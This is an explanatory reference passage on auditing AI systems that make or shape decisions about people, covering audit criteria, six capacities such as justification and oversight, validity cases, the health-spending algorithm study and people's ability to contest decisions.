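# Auditing AI systems that make or shape decisions about people: required capacities and evidence

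## Decisions about people, and what an audit of them has to show

Organisations use AI systems to screen job applicants, assess benefit claims and judge creditworthiness, and many people bring their health and money problems to AI chatbots. An audit of such a system uses evidence to check systematically whether the system and the organisation running it meet stated criteria. Some audits examine a single property, such as bias. A multi-capacity audit examines several, each framed as a capacity, meaning something the system and the organisation have to show they can do.

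*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes a hiring system that evaluates recorded job interviews. Applicants film themselves answering questions. One module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, turns them into a score from 0 to 100 per cent fit. No person takes part in the evaluation. The employer can then rank applicants by score and invite those at the top. The company that develops such a system is its provider, and the employer that uses it on applicants is its deployer.

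Someone who cannot stop panicking at night may turn to a chatbot. According to the Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026), much of the development of AI for mental-health self-care is based on a sense that the need for care far exceeds the supply; in England one adult in five has a common mental health condition. Researchers have begun to test how chatbots respond to users in distress. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) uses 810 conversations with nine chatbots, in which a language model played the user.

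The hiring system makes a decision, while the chatbot shapes its user's decision, such as whether to ring a doctor or stop taking a medicine. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how an AI system ranks paths, formats options and simulates advice, so that some futures seem reachable and others go unnoticed. The boundary between making and shaping a decision is not sharp. If a recruiter sees the score and makes the final choice, the hiring system is shaping the recruiter's decision. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts AI outputs themselves as decisions, in a sociological sense, whenever they allocate opportunities or rule out alternatives.

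The difference between making a decision and shaping one still matters to an auditor. A rejected job applicant has a result, a date and an employer to complain to, while someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice gets no notice of a result and may never connect the advice with what happened next. An auditor of the chatbot therefore has to look for evidence in its conversations and in how people fare afterwards.

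### Audit, assurance and evidence

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), a test yields observations under particular conditions, whereas an auditor must judge whether the evidence is adequate for the stated objective and specify the limits of that judgement.

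Assurance is the wider term, covering any process that gives others grounded confidence in a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) likewise treat audit as one element of assurance, but they reserve "audit" for a check of outcomes, mostly after deployment. Their assurance procedure also covers the process behind those outcomes. They tried it on a tool that allocates housing assistance in a public agency and on one that tags business documents in a large firm, interviewing the people involved and examining data, models and experimental results. They took it as a widely accepted premise that a better process causes better outcomes, and did not try to demonstrate it. An organisation relies on the same premise when it offers extensive records of its procedures as proof that its system treats people well.

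A criterion is a statement definite enough to check, such as "An applicant's score does not depend on the file format of the video." "The system is fair" is not definite enough. Evidence is whatever bears on whether the system or organisation meets the criterion, such as test results, logs, documents and interviews. A provider's statement that its system has some capacity does not count as evidence, and *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) sets out what would have to accompany it: a defined condition, a success criterion and a documented failure boundary. Even real evidence may be irrelevant to a claim, contradict it or support only part of it. For example, a validation study on engineering graduates supports only part of a claim about warehouse applicants.

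Audits also differ in who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or partner examines a supplier, as when an employer checks hiring software before buying it. A third-party audit is done by someone outside that relationship, though Kim and colleagues require only that the assessors be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that external audit "adds independence and loses access".

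### From a capacity to a consequence

A capacity is too broad to check directly, so an auditor needs a criterion that states what having the capacity would mean for this system. The test is the procedure for checking the criterion, and the evidence comes from the test and the organisation's records. The threshold sets the minimum acceptable result, and the consequence is what the organisation must do if the result falls short.

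Published frameworks use similar chains under other names. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) links regulation to claim, risk or policy, control, evidence and audit, then back to governance, so that a failed control invalidates the claim that depends on it. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, arranges its AI toolkit by control, objective, risk indicators and suggested evidence.

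*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the auditing organisation Eticas, gives a complete numerical example of how a risk is measured and graded. The risk is that a model reveals personal data that someone entered earlier. The figures come from a public benchmark run on GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023, so they illustrate the method, not how current models behave. With no example to imitate, the model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials. The rate was 51% after one demonstration of a model disclosing them and 84% after three. Eticas converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 on its scale, and the worst severity sets the grade at E, the lowest.

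The average of those three rates is 45%, which would hide what a deployer most needs to know: the model refused a plain request but complied under light pressure. The thresholds involve judgement too. Eticas assigns its top severity to disclosure rates of 60% or more, but lowers the threshold to 30% when a model repeats personal data memorised in training, because the user is unaware of the exposure. It calls these bands a first-pass calibration and keeps most of its other thresholds private, so an outsider can check this grade but would struggle to check the rest.

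The same links can apply to the hiring system. The capacity is justification, which means showing that there is support for using a claim about a person the way the employer does.

The employer first has to write down what a high score means. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a common mistake in doing this. A model may accurately predict retention from education and work history, and an employer may then read a low score as a lack of diligence, although retention also depends on working conditions and outside job offers. If the employer claims only that the score predicts performance in this job, one criterion that follows is stability, which means that changing an irrelevant detail in an application must not change who gets an invitation.

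To test stability, the auditor scores every application twice, changing only, say, the file format. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) reports such an audit of two commercial products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality for use in hiring. Both showed substantial instability, and the auditors concluded that neither could count as a valid testing instrument. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the study's 94 participants came from a narrow pool of technical graduate students. The study also did not follow anyone into a job. These limits are minor for a stability criterion, because a product that gives one person materially different results for different file formats is defective whoever the person is.

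*Evidence.* The test gives each applicant two scores. The useful figure is the flip rate, the share of applicants for whom only one of the two scores clears the employer's cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, someone who scores 72 in one format and 66 in another gets an interview or a rejection depending on the file format. The two sets of scores can correlate strongly even when the flip rate is high, because many applicants may score close to the cut-off.

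The employer and auditor set the threshold before seeing results. They could choose one per cent, but no statistical rule requires that figure. The US standards agency NIST advises organisations to define acceptable limits for performance and the corrections to make when a system exceeds them.

*Consequence.* If 40 of 1,000 applicants flip, the rate is 4% and the system fails. The employer stops ranking by score, has people review the applications that the system rejected, and retests once the provider has changed the software. Without some such step, nobody has to act on the audit. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without sanctions, and that the purpose of a sanction is to get the system updated.

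An employer whose system passes still needs evidence that high scorers do the job better, because a stable score can measure the wrong thing. That evidence is harder to get, since the employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The result is also narrow. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on language models, ties readiness for deployment to one configuration and one scope of delegation. A new model, prompt or screening rule can invalidate the basis for the earlier decision.

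### Six capacities

Justification is one of six capacities that recur, under various names, across the published frameworks. The grouping is this reference's own.

| Capacity | Question |
|---|---|
| Justification | Does evidence support the claim about a person, or the claimed benefit to them, for the use made of it? |
| Safe conduct | Does the system behave acceptably towards the person, including in rare and dangerous situations? |
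| Reconstruction | Can someone establish afterwards what the system did, in what context and on whose responsibility? |
| Oversight | Can people understand, override and stop the system? |
| Challenge | Can the affected person learn that AI was involved, get reasons and dispute the result? |
| Correction | Can the organisation put right a wrong result and its effects on the person, and prevent a repeat? |

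Fairness has no separate row because unequal treatment can arise under any of the six. For example, a score may predict performance well for one group and badly for another, and an appeals form in only one language shuts out people who can't read that language.

Several of these questions concern the organisation at least as much as the software. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public systems, examines whether the institution receiving a system has the authority, staff and workflows to use it responsibly. This matters for oversight because, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a supervisor needs to know the system's limits and have the authority to reject its recommendations without penalty, and merely pressing an approval button does not count as supervision.

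An audit should test the capacities separately because a system can have one and lack another. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* describes an output that has well-supported evidence attached but reaches people as a recommendation nobody is in a position to challenge. Strength in one capacity does not make up for such a gap, so some frameworks use a gate, which is a minimum score on one capacity that applies regardless of the other scores. For example, a chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts should fail even if it keeps immaculate records.

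Some capacities also depend on others. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test of whether people can challenge an AI-backed decision. Anyone affected should be able to find out how to contest the decision, have an impartial reviewer reconsider it without long delay, and receive reasons and a remedy they can understand. The reviewer needs guaranteed access to the record, so the applicant's right of appeal is worth very little if the employer did not keep one.

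### Published frameworks organised by capacity

The closest published matches concern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five dimensions, each with a question:

- *Action recoverability*: what happened? The evidence is the fraction of policy-relevant actions in the record, and the fraction of required details that an auditor can recover for each.
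- *Lifecycle coverage*: in what context? Here the measure is the fraction of execution phases that the record covers, along with how much is missing.
- *Policy checkability*: can an auditor decide whether the action complied with policy?
- *Responsibility attribution*: who was responsible? The measure is the fraction of actions with a complete chain of responsibility.
- *Evidence integrity*: is the evidence trustworthy? Records rank from unprotected, through append-only and hash-chained (each entry carries a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes later tampering), to signed.

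All five fall under reconstruction, and they apply to hiring with little change. An employer might overlook lifecycle coverage, but without it, a log could contain every applicant's final score and still not show that a recruiter had rerun the system until a favoured candidate passed. An agent could also do well on all five while treating people badly, because harmful conduct can be fully recorded.

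*AgentStripes* (2026) is a maturity model that rates each of an agent's capabilities from the contents of its code repository, with some capabilities acting as gates. On the gate for whether an agent's purpose is documented, the judges agreed perfectly, but they passed every repository, so the result doesn't show whether they would also agree on what counts as a failure.

For mental-health systems, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) proposes five axes of evaluation and ties each to a package of evidence for clinical validation and regulatory submission. Clinical validation belongs under justification because it tests whether the claimed benefit is real. The paper claims that a system passing on all five axes would have the evidence needed for US device authorisation and EU conformity assessment. That remains a design goal, since the paper also says that most deployed mental-health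 chatbots have not been evaluated on any of them.

More general guidance covers several parts of the table. *The 10 guardrails*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes testing against defined acceptance criteria, which corresponds to safe conduct; enabling human intervention, which corresponds to oversight; and telling people about AI-enabled decisions, which is the first step of challenge. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds explanations, corrected data, reconsideration and, where appropriate, compensation, which cover most of the rest of challenge and correction.

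### The 2020 internal audit procedure

Much of this work builds on *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own systems before launch. The procedure borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, industries with a long history of documenting their work, and has five stages. In scoping, auditors review the system's intended use and likely social impact. In mapping, they identify the people involved and start a list of possible failures. In artefact collection, they gather the documents that describe the data and the model. In testing, they probe the system for the failures they ranked as most serious. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and produce a plan to reduce the risks, a history file and a final report.

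The procedure can end in a decision not to build the system. Raji and colleagues applied it to two hypothetical projects, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse. The photo booth could go ahead after changes such as more diverse training data. The screening tool might stall or be abandoned, because its errors could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

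Kim and colleagues would call this assurance, since it covers process as well as outcomes. As an account of what an audit should establish, it has two gaps. The standard is the company's own set of principles, so a company with undemanding principles can pass easily. The paper also raises the question of how close to parity a classifier's performance across groups must be, but suggests only that tolerances like those in safety engineering could be developed. Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen frameworks, including this one, and objected instead to its reliance on documents and one-off reviews. Their own framework did better in the comparison, but they had designed the benchmark themselves.

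People who accept all six capacities can still hold any of four main views about what an audit should put first. The first is that an audit should establish above all whether claims about a person, and claimed benefits to them, have adequate support. The second starts from what the affected person can do, so *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examines who can invoke each instrument that governs a system. The third puts control first and calls for records that let an outsider reconstruct events, and for people with the knowledge and authority to stop the system. The fourth is that existing schemes, including the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, already require much of this evidence, so it is sensible to use them and fill their gaps.

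## The case for auditing whether claims about a person are justified

An AI system that sorts people produces claims about them, such as that an applicant will soon leave or that a patient needs extra care. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that neither lawful handling of the data nor accurate prediction shows that such a claim justifies what happens to the person next. On this view, an audit has to begin with the evidence for the claim.

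Without evidence of whether a claim about a person is justified, the other capacities lose much of their value. A complete log can record an unfounded claim without showing that it is unfounded. A supervisor can stop the system but has no grounds for deciding when to do so. The affected person may have a right of appeal, but Mukundan and colleagues point out that nobody can meaningfully contest a claim that no evidence could confirm or refute.

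Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that fairness also depends on validity. Developers of tools that predict reoffending often train them on rearrests. Police arrest some groups more often than others for similar conduct, so a model that predicts rearrest accurately can still predict reoffending poorly. An auditor who finds equal error rates for rearrest across groups has therefore learned little about whether the tool treats people fairly. Coston and colleagues also note that the 2020 internal audit procedure of Raji and colleagues does not focus on validity, and that pre-release checklists tend to assume the tool will be released.

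### Construct, internal and external validity

The employer in the earlier example reads a low retention score as a lack of diligence. Even if the model predicts retention accurately, the employer still has to show three things to justify that reading, and social scientists have a name for each.

Construct validity concerns what the score means, in this case whether a forecast of retention also measures diligence. An auditor can compare the score with a separate measure of the same trait, such as supervisors' ratings of how carefully people work, and can test whether the score tracks things unrelated to the trait, such as the distance from home to work. Neither check is conclusive. Supervisors may mark down the same people for the same bad reasons, and Coston and colleagues warn that a comparison measure can share the faults of the measure under test.

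Internal validity concerns the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The term usually has a causal sense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) frames it as whether access to AI caused the difference between two groups. Mukundan and colleagues ask for support for whatever relationship the organisation asserts. If that relationship is causal, the main threat is a confounder, which influences both the inputs and the outcome. For example, if an employer gave graduates of one college better managers, those graduates would stay longer, and the college would appear to be the reason. The paper's medical example is a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, which may instead learn to recognise signs of portable X-ray equipment. Such a model scores well at first but fails in a hospital that works differently.

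External validity concerns the people and the setting. Even within one kind of job, a model built five years ago may fail for today's applicants. Mukundan and colleagues argue that no general statistical procedure can show that a dataset represents the people a system will meet. The deployer has to know how the data was produced and who the applicants or patients will be.

They go further for language models, arguing that the possible prompts to a chatbot form no defined population, so no sample of prompts can represent them and a performance guarantee based on sampling has no basis. They allow that a very specific context could change this. A chatbot with a settled group of users may provide one, but only after launch, when its provider can sample their conversations.

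### Why accuracy cannot certify a hidden trait

Nobody observes diligence directly. The employer sees a work history and, later, whether the person stayed. Several accounts of how diligent the person is can fit those observations equally well.

In an invented example, 80% of new staff whose previous job was long stay for two years, compared with 60% of those whose previous job was short. One explanation is that diligent people stay with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.5, and that three quarters of the long-job group are diligent, compared with one quarter of the short-job group. That gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80 for the long-job group and 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60 for the short-job group, which matches the observed rates exactly.

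If we replace "diligent" with "lives near the workplace" and keep every number, the explanation fits just as exactly, even though diligence now has no part in it and may be equally common in both groups. A mixture of the two explanations can also fit. All of these explanations give the same forecasts with the same accuracy, so the employer cannot use accuracy to tell which is true. With more data of the same kind, the employer could estimate the 80% and the 60% more precisely but still could not tell which explanation is true.

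Statisticians call this non-identifiability. One distribution of the observed variables, P(X), is compatible with infinitely many joint distributions, P(X, Z), that include the hidden variables Z. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) likewise points out that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so a modeller also needs experiments and expert knowledge. The employer could record where people live, or pay the travel costs of some new staff chosen at random. If distance explains the gap in retention, the payments should narrow it.

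A related problem arises when a relevant variable is measurable but missing from the model. Suppose that retention Y depends on the length of the previous job, X, and on the quality of the team a person joins, Z:

Y = βX + γZ + noise

The noise is unrelated to X and Z. If the employer leaves out team quality and fits a straight line to X alone, the slope tends towards

β + γ × Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

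Suppose the true coefficient β is 0.4, the omitted coefficient γ is 0.5, and the variance of X is 1. Suppose also that the covariance of X and Z is 0.3, because people with long previous jobs tend to get the better teams. The slope is then 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 / 1 = 0.55. The employer credits applicants with an effect more than a third larger than the true one, and the extra 0.15 is due to the teams.

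Adding applicants would not fix the error, because the estimate would still converge to 0.55. Testing the model at a second site does reveal it. Managers there assign teams at random, so the covariance is zero and the slope is 0.4, which means the first site's model exaggerates the differences between the second site's applicants. At the first site, 0.55 is still the best slope for forecasting from job length alone, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about the applicant.

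### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues place the burden of proof on the organisation that relies on a claim about a person. The organisation must substantiate the claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence warrants, and provide effective ways to challenge and correct it. It does this in a document called a Validity Case, which links the evidence and assumptions behind the claim to permitted uses, independent review, monitoring and remedies. Each claim needs its own Validity Case, even if two claims come from the same score. For example, "this person will probably leave within two years" and "this person lacks diligence" require different evidence.

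Mukundan and colleagues base their legal argument on *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right grounded in dignity and autonomy. The judgment requires any intrusion on privacy to be proportionate to its purpose. They extend that scrutiny from the collection of information to the claims that organisations derive from it. A benefit that depends on an inference would then help justify an intrusion only as far as the evidence supports the inference. The extension is their own argument, though they also build on provisions about validity in the EU AI Act and in NIST's playbook for managing AI risks.

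For the retention score, the questions and evidence could look like this:

| Question for the employer | Evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What does a low score mean? | A written definition, and a comparison with a separate measure of the trait | Drop the claim about diligence and keep, at most, a forecast of retention |
| What relationship does the employer assert, and what else could explain it? | Analysis of pay, teams and past hiring practice; an experiment where possible | Stop treating the score as information about the applicant's character |
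| Does the relationship hold for these applicants and this job? | Recent results for the same job, broken down by group | Confine the score to the jobs where it holds |
| What may recruiters do with the score? | A list of permitted uses, and records that recruiters keep to it | Withdraw the score from decisions outside the list |
| How can an applicant get a wrong claim changed? | Cases in which a review changed the result | Stop rejecting people on the score |

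A system that fails on one row may still be usable for some purposes. An employer who cannot support the claim about diligence may still have a turnover forecast that is sound enough for planning how many people to recruit. Rejecting individuals based on that forecast is harder to defend, because the employer's own shift schedules may be causing people to leave.

Mukundan and colleagues propose obligations that rise with the difficulty of the inference. A system with low validity risk needs standard testing, documentation and reporting. A high-risk system needs restricted deployment, independent oversight, continuous monitoring and a right to contest. Where data cannot reveal the trait, they would prohibit or strictly limit automated decisions. They presume high risk for traits inferred from behaviour, such as credit risk and intent, and presume strongly against automated inference of trustworthiness,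 cultural fit or moral character. Under this proposal, a system must meet the validity requirements for its level before anyone weighs its benefits against its harms.

Sorting claims into the paper's categories will cause disputes. Diligence could count as a behavioural trait, because psychologists have questionnaires for something close to it. It could also count as a value judgement, if a manager uses it to mean a willingness to stay late. A regulator has to settle that question before using the categories to decide what to do, and an employer has good reason to prefer that diligence be treated as a trait.

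### Language models in health care

Claims about a benefit need the same scrutiny as claims about a person. Mukundan and colleagues describe several proxy measures that developers use to evaluate language models for health care. Medical exam questions are well formed and have settled answers, while a real patient may have an ambiguous history and missing results. Readers have rated chatbot replies as more empathetic than doctors' replies, but they were rating warm wording, and clinical empathy also involves a continuing relationship and attention to cues that text cannot convey. A hallucination rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, counts invented citations together with wrong doses. Ratings of a summary's fluency do not show whether the next doctor can use it to take over a patient's care safely.

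*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with a single error rate. A 2023 version of GPT-4 summarised doctors' notes from 100 emergency visits, and doctors checked the summaries. About 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out something relevant. A senior doctor then scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the mean was only 0.57. Hallucinations had a lower mean score than omissions or inaccuracies, but the worst single error was a hallucination in which a summary attributed a patient's condition to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

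The 42% also partly reflects the test material. Of the 48 hallucinations that Williams and colleagues sorted by type, 15, including the stroke, were guesses that filled gaps where someone had removed text to protect patients' privacy. A hospital working with complete notes might see fewer of these errors. The model is old, and its rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the same questions apply to any new rate.

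A claim that a chatbot helps patients is broader still, because it concerns what people do with the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reports a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with the help of a language model or another source. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) did well when tested alone, but the participants using them did not. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots and rated between 5% and 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. These ratings measure safety more directly than an exam score does, but they do not show how many patients would have acted on the unsafe answers.

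### Health spending as a measure of health need

The best-documented failure of construct validity concerns a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied it at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically for enrolment, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

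The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the next year without using race, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only whether a given score meant the same costs for each group would have passed it. But the hospital was using the score to find people who needed care, and at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this gap to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and the likely reasons include poorer access to care and less trust in it.

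The researchers produced two easily confused estimates of the effect on enrolment. In a simulation, they swapped healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different targets, and the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The second comparison is the better guide to what a developer gains by changing the target.

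The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Doctors' judgement had done much less to reduce the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

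More data would not have solved this problem, and some data makes it worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, including past spending and demographics, while the other used 128, all about current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

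In their explanation, a developer should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, since offences there more often lead to arrest. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. An auditor who rewards accuracy in predicting arrest would then choose the model that is worse at predicting crime.

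This case is strong evidence for examining claims first, because a check on costs alone found almost nothing wrong. The researchers could measure need separately from spending because the hospital held diagnoses and laboratory results. Many audits will lack such data, as when an employer's system rates diligence, for which there is no comparable test.

### When the objective itself is wrong

A claim can be well supported and still serve a bad purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it starts after an institution has chosen its objective. They call this risk "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and then reaches the public with the authority of an audit. Their remedy is a "power test" with four questions.

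- *Who defined the problem?* The audit should name who chose the objective and the proxies, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation.
- *Who controls the system?* This covers ownership of the data and model, and whether an institution can change supplier without losing essential data or services.
- *Who gets the benefits and who bears the errors?* An agency may save money by shifting delay and paperwork onto applicants.
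- *Who can contest the decision?* Affected people should have routes to correction, and a say in the objective before deployment.

Ragnedda and Ruiu use the health-spending algorithm as their main example. They attribute the rise to 46.5% to a better proxy, but it came from the simulation. The example supports them less than it seems to, because the algorithm's stated goal was to identify health needs, and an auditor who asked for evidence of construct validity would have caught the error without asking about power.

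Their objection would be much stronger if one fact were different. The care programme existed partly to reduce costs. If the health system had said it wanted to find expensive patients and had claimed nothing about need, the score would have measured what the health system said it measured, and the Validity Case could have passed. Sicker Black patients would still have missed out on care, and anyone who objected would have had to question the objective.

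Critics may reply that auditors should not make public policy. Ragnedda and Ruiu agree, but say the objective is already a policy choice, and treating it as a technical specification only shields it from scrutiny. Their test is meant to make the choice visible and assign responsibility for it. That seems right, but no test result shows that an aim is legitimate. An auditor can check whether an institution recorded its alternatives and named its proxies. A legislature, regulator or court has to judge the aim itself. Mukundan and colleagues leave room for that judgment by weighing benefits against harms after the validity checks, and an audit that ended with those checks would miss the question of legitimacy.

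### Would the burden of proof block useful forecasts?

A clinic may be able to predict which patients will miss appointments, and ring them the day before, without knowing why they miss them. If every forecast needed a proven cause, the clinic would have to stop making these calls, and patients would be worse off.

Mukundan and colleagues answer that the burden applies when an organisation relies on a claim in a way that has consequences, and that the organisation must then support the relationship it asserts. The clinic asserts only that certain patients are more likely to miss appointments, so it needs evidence that the forecast works for its own patients. It would need more evidence if it began to describe those patients as irresponsible and moved them down a waiting list. In the retention example, too, the slope of 0.55 is good enough for planning recruitment at the first site.

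Evidence for a consequential forecast is sometimes available. Coston and colleagues describe the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child maltreatment by the risk that the child will later be removed from home. Removal is an agency's decision and only a proxy for harm, so researchers checked the score against hospital records. They found that it also identified children at higher risk of emergency visits or admissions for injury. The records provide evidence from outside the agency's decisions, though they do not settle whether the agency should use the tool.

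The reply is less convincing on the burden of testing. For medical systems, Mukundan and colleagues would forbid deployment without prospective validation, which means testing forecasts on new patients from the population the system will serve. A hospital can do this by recording forecasts for some months without acting on them, but a small clinic may not be able to. An employer would have to hire some low scorers to learn how well they do the job, and few employers are likely to do that voluntarily.

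Refusing a forecast also means that someone must still decide without it, which the argument tends to overlook. Mukundan and colleagues would leave judgements of trustworthiness or cultural fit to people, but a recruiter's impression of an applicant usually hasn't been validated by a study either. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that algorithmic tools can judge risk better than people. An auditor who finds weak support for a score should therefore ask for evidence supporting the practice that would replace it.

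## The case for auditing what the affected person can do

Even a well-supported score is wrong about some people. If an employer's forecast is right for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for 100 in every 1,000, and no validation study can identify those 100. One view is that auditors should therefore start from the affected person's position and ask whether that person can learn that AI was involved, understand the result, dispute it and get it corrected. The answers depend on two of the organisation's capacities, challenge and correction.

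### The capability approach

The philosophical basis for this view is the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which assesses a policy or institution by what people are able to do and be as a result of it. A functioning is what a person actually achieves, and a capability is a functioning the person could really choose. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Capabilities in this sense belong to people, unlike capacities, which belong to a system and the organisation running it.

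Resources turn into capabilities only under the right personal, social or environmental conditions, which the literature calls conversion factors. A bicycle greatly extends what someone can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert. Similarly, a right of appeal helps an applicant who knows about the decision and has time to fill in the form.

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) turn this into a method for auditing medical AI. Their main question is which conversion factors the developers assumed patients have. The health-spending algorithm fits this analysis well because past spending tracks need only among people who can get care.

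The worked example is an imagined company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select patients from health records. If the developers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the programme won't work for people in insecure housing. If they discard scanned records because of missing data, they may exclude patients of clinics in underserved areas. A test result could be missing because a patient had no transport to the clinic, or because the patient carefully measures blood sugar at home. In the audit, the developers document how they built the tool, software flags the passages relevant to conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists compare those passages with what patients would need to benefit.

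This method can show before launch whom a tool is likely to leave out. A patient the tool passes over after launch also needs a way to object.

### Four questions about who can act

*Between Niti and Nyaya* applies Sen's thinking to the rules that govern AI in public bodies. Sen distinguishes niti, meaning formal rules and institutions, from nyaya, meaning what they deliver in people's lives. Nobody can observe those results while a policy is still taking shape, so the researchers look instead for the mechanisms that a person would need. They put four questions to each instrument, such as a law, an executive order or a plan:

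- Which people does the instrument affect?
- Which harms does it monitor?
- Where can someone take a complaint?
- Who has the power to put things right?

An instrument that covers only the first two questions provides procedural visibility, which lets the state see what it is running. Covering the last two as well adds public contestability, which lets the affected person do something about it.

The researchers applied the questions to North Carolina. They gathered 49 documents from 19 states, including 31 about North Carolina, and worked out the date and legal force of North Carolina's main provisions. They also interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four after. Language models helped sort passages by theme, but people made every judgement about legal force.

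By 8 September 2026, the state's agencies had a duty to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor and audit them, and notify people whom a system might affect. However, the document that imposes the notice duty expressly creates no right enforceable against the state. If an agency fails to give notice, its superiors can act but the affected person cannot. The researchers distinguish this agency duty from a right that a person can invoke. They found no instrument in effect that gave anyone an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a decision by the state.

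The roadmap recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027, and staff to handle escalated concerns by December 2027. It also contains a commitment that AI will not make final decisions on benefits. This commitment keeps a person responsible but gives claimants no new way to complain. Claimants can already see their case file and appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and the courts, but those who do not know that AI was involved have little reason to question its role.

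Events happened in this order because a governor can tell agencies to list their systems, whereas a right to sue needs the legislature. One council member contrasted the roadmap, which "has recommendations", with the budget, which "has mandates".

The researchers spoke to no residents, and their documents leave out the state's 2026 budget law, which may have changed some of what they found. They also accept that an agency duty can work even when people have no private right to enforce it. But duties set by the executive are easy to withdraw. A 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to give people notice and a chance to opt out, and its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories. A 2026 Colorado law takes a middle course by giving consumers rights to notice, correction and human review that only the attorney general can enforce.

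The lesson for auditors is to ask both whether a duty exists and who can act when it is breached. The researchers also warn that inventories and a public roadmap may win trust before anyone can contest a decision. They have not shown that this happens, but a published audit could plausibly have the same effect.

### Evidence about one's own case

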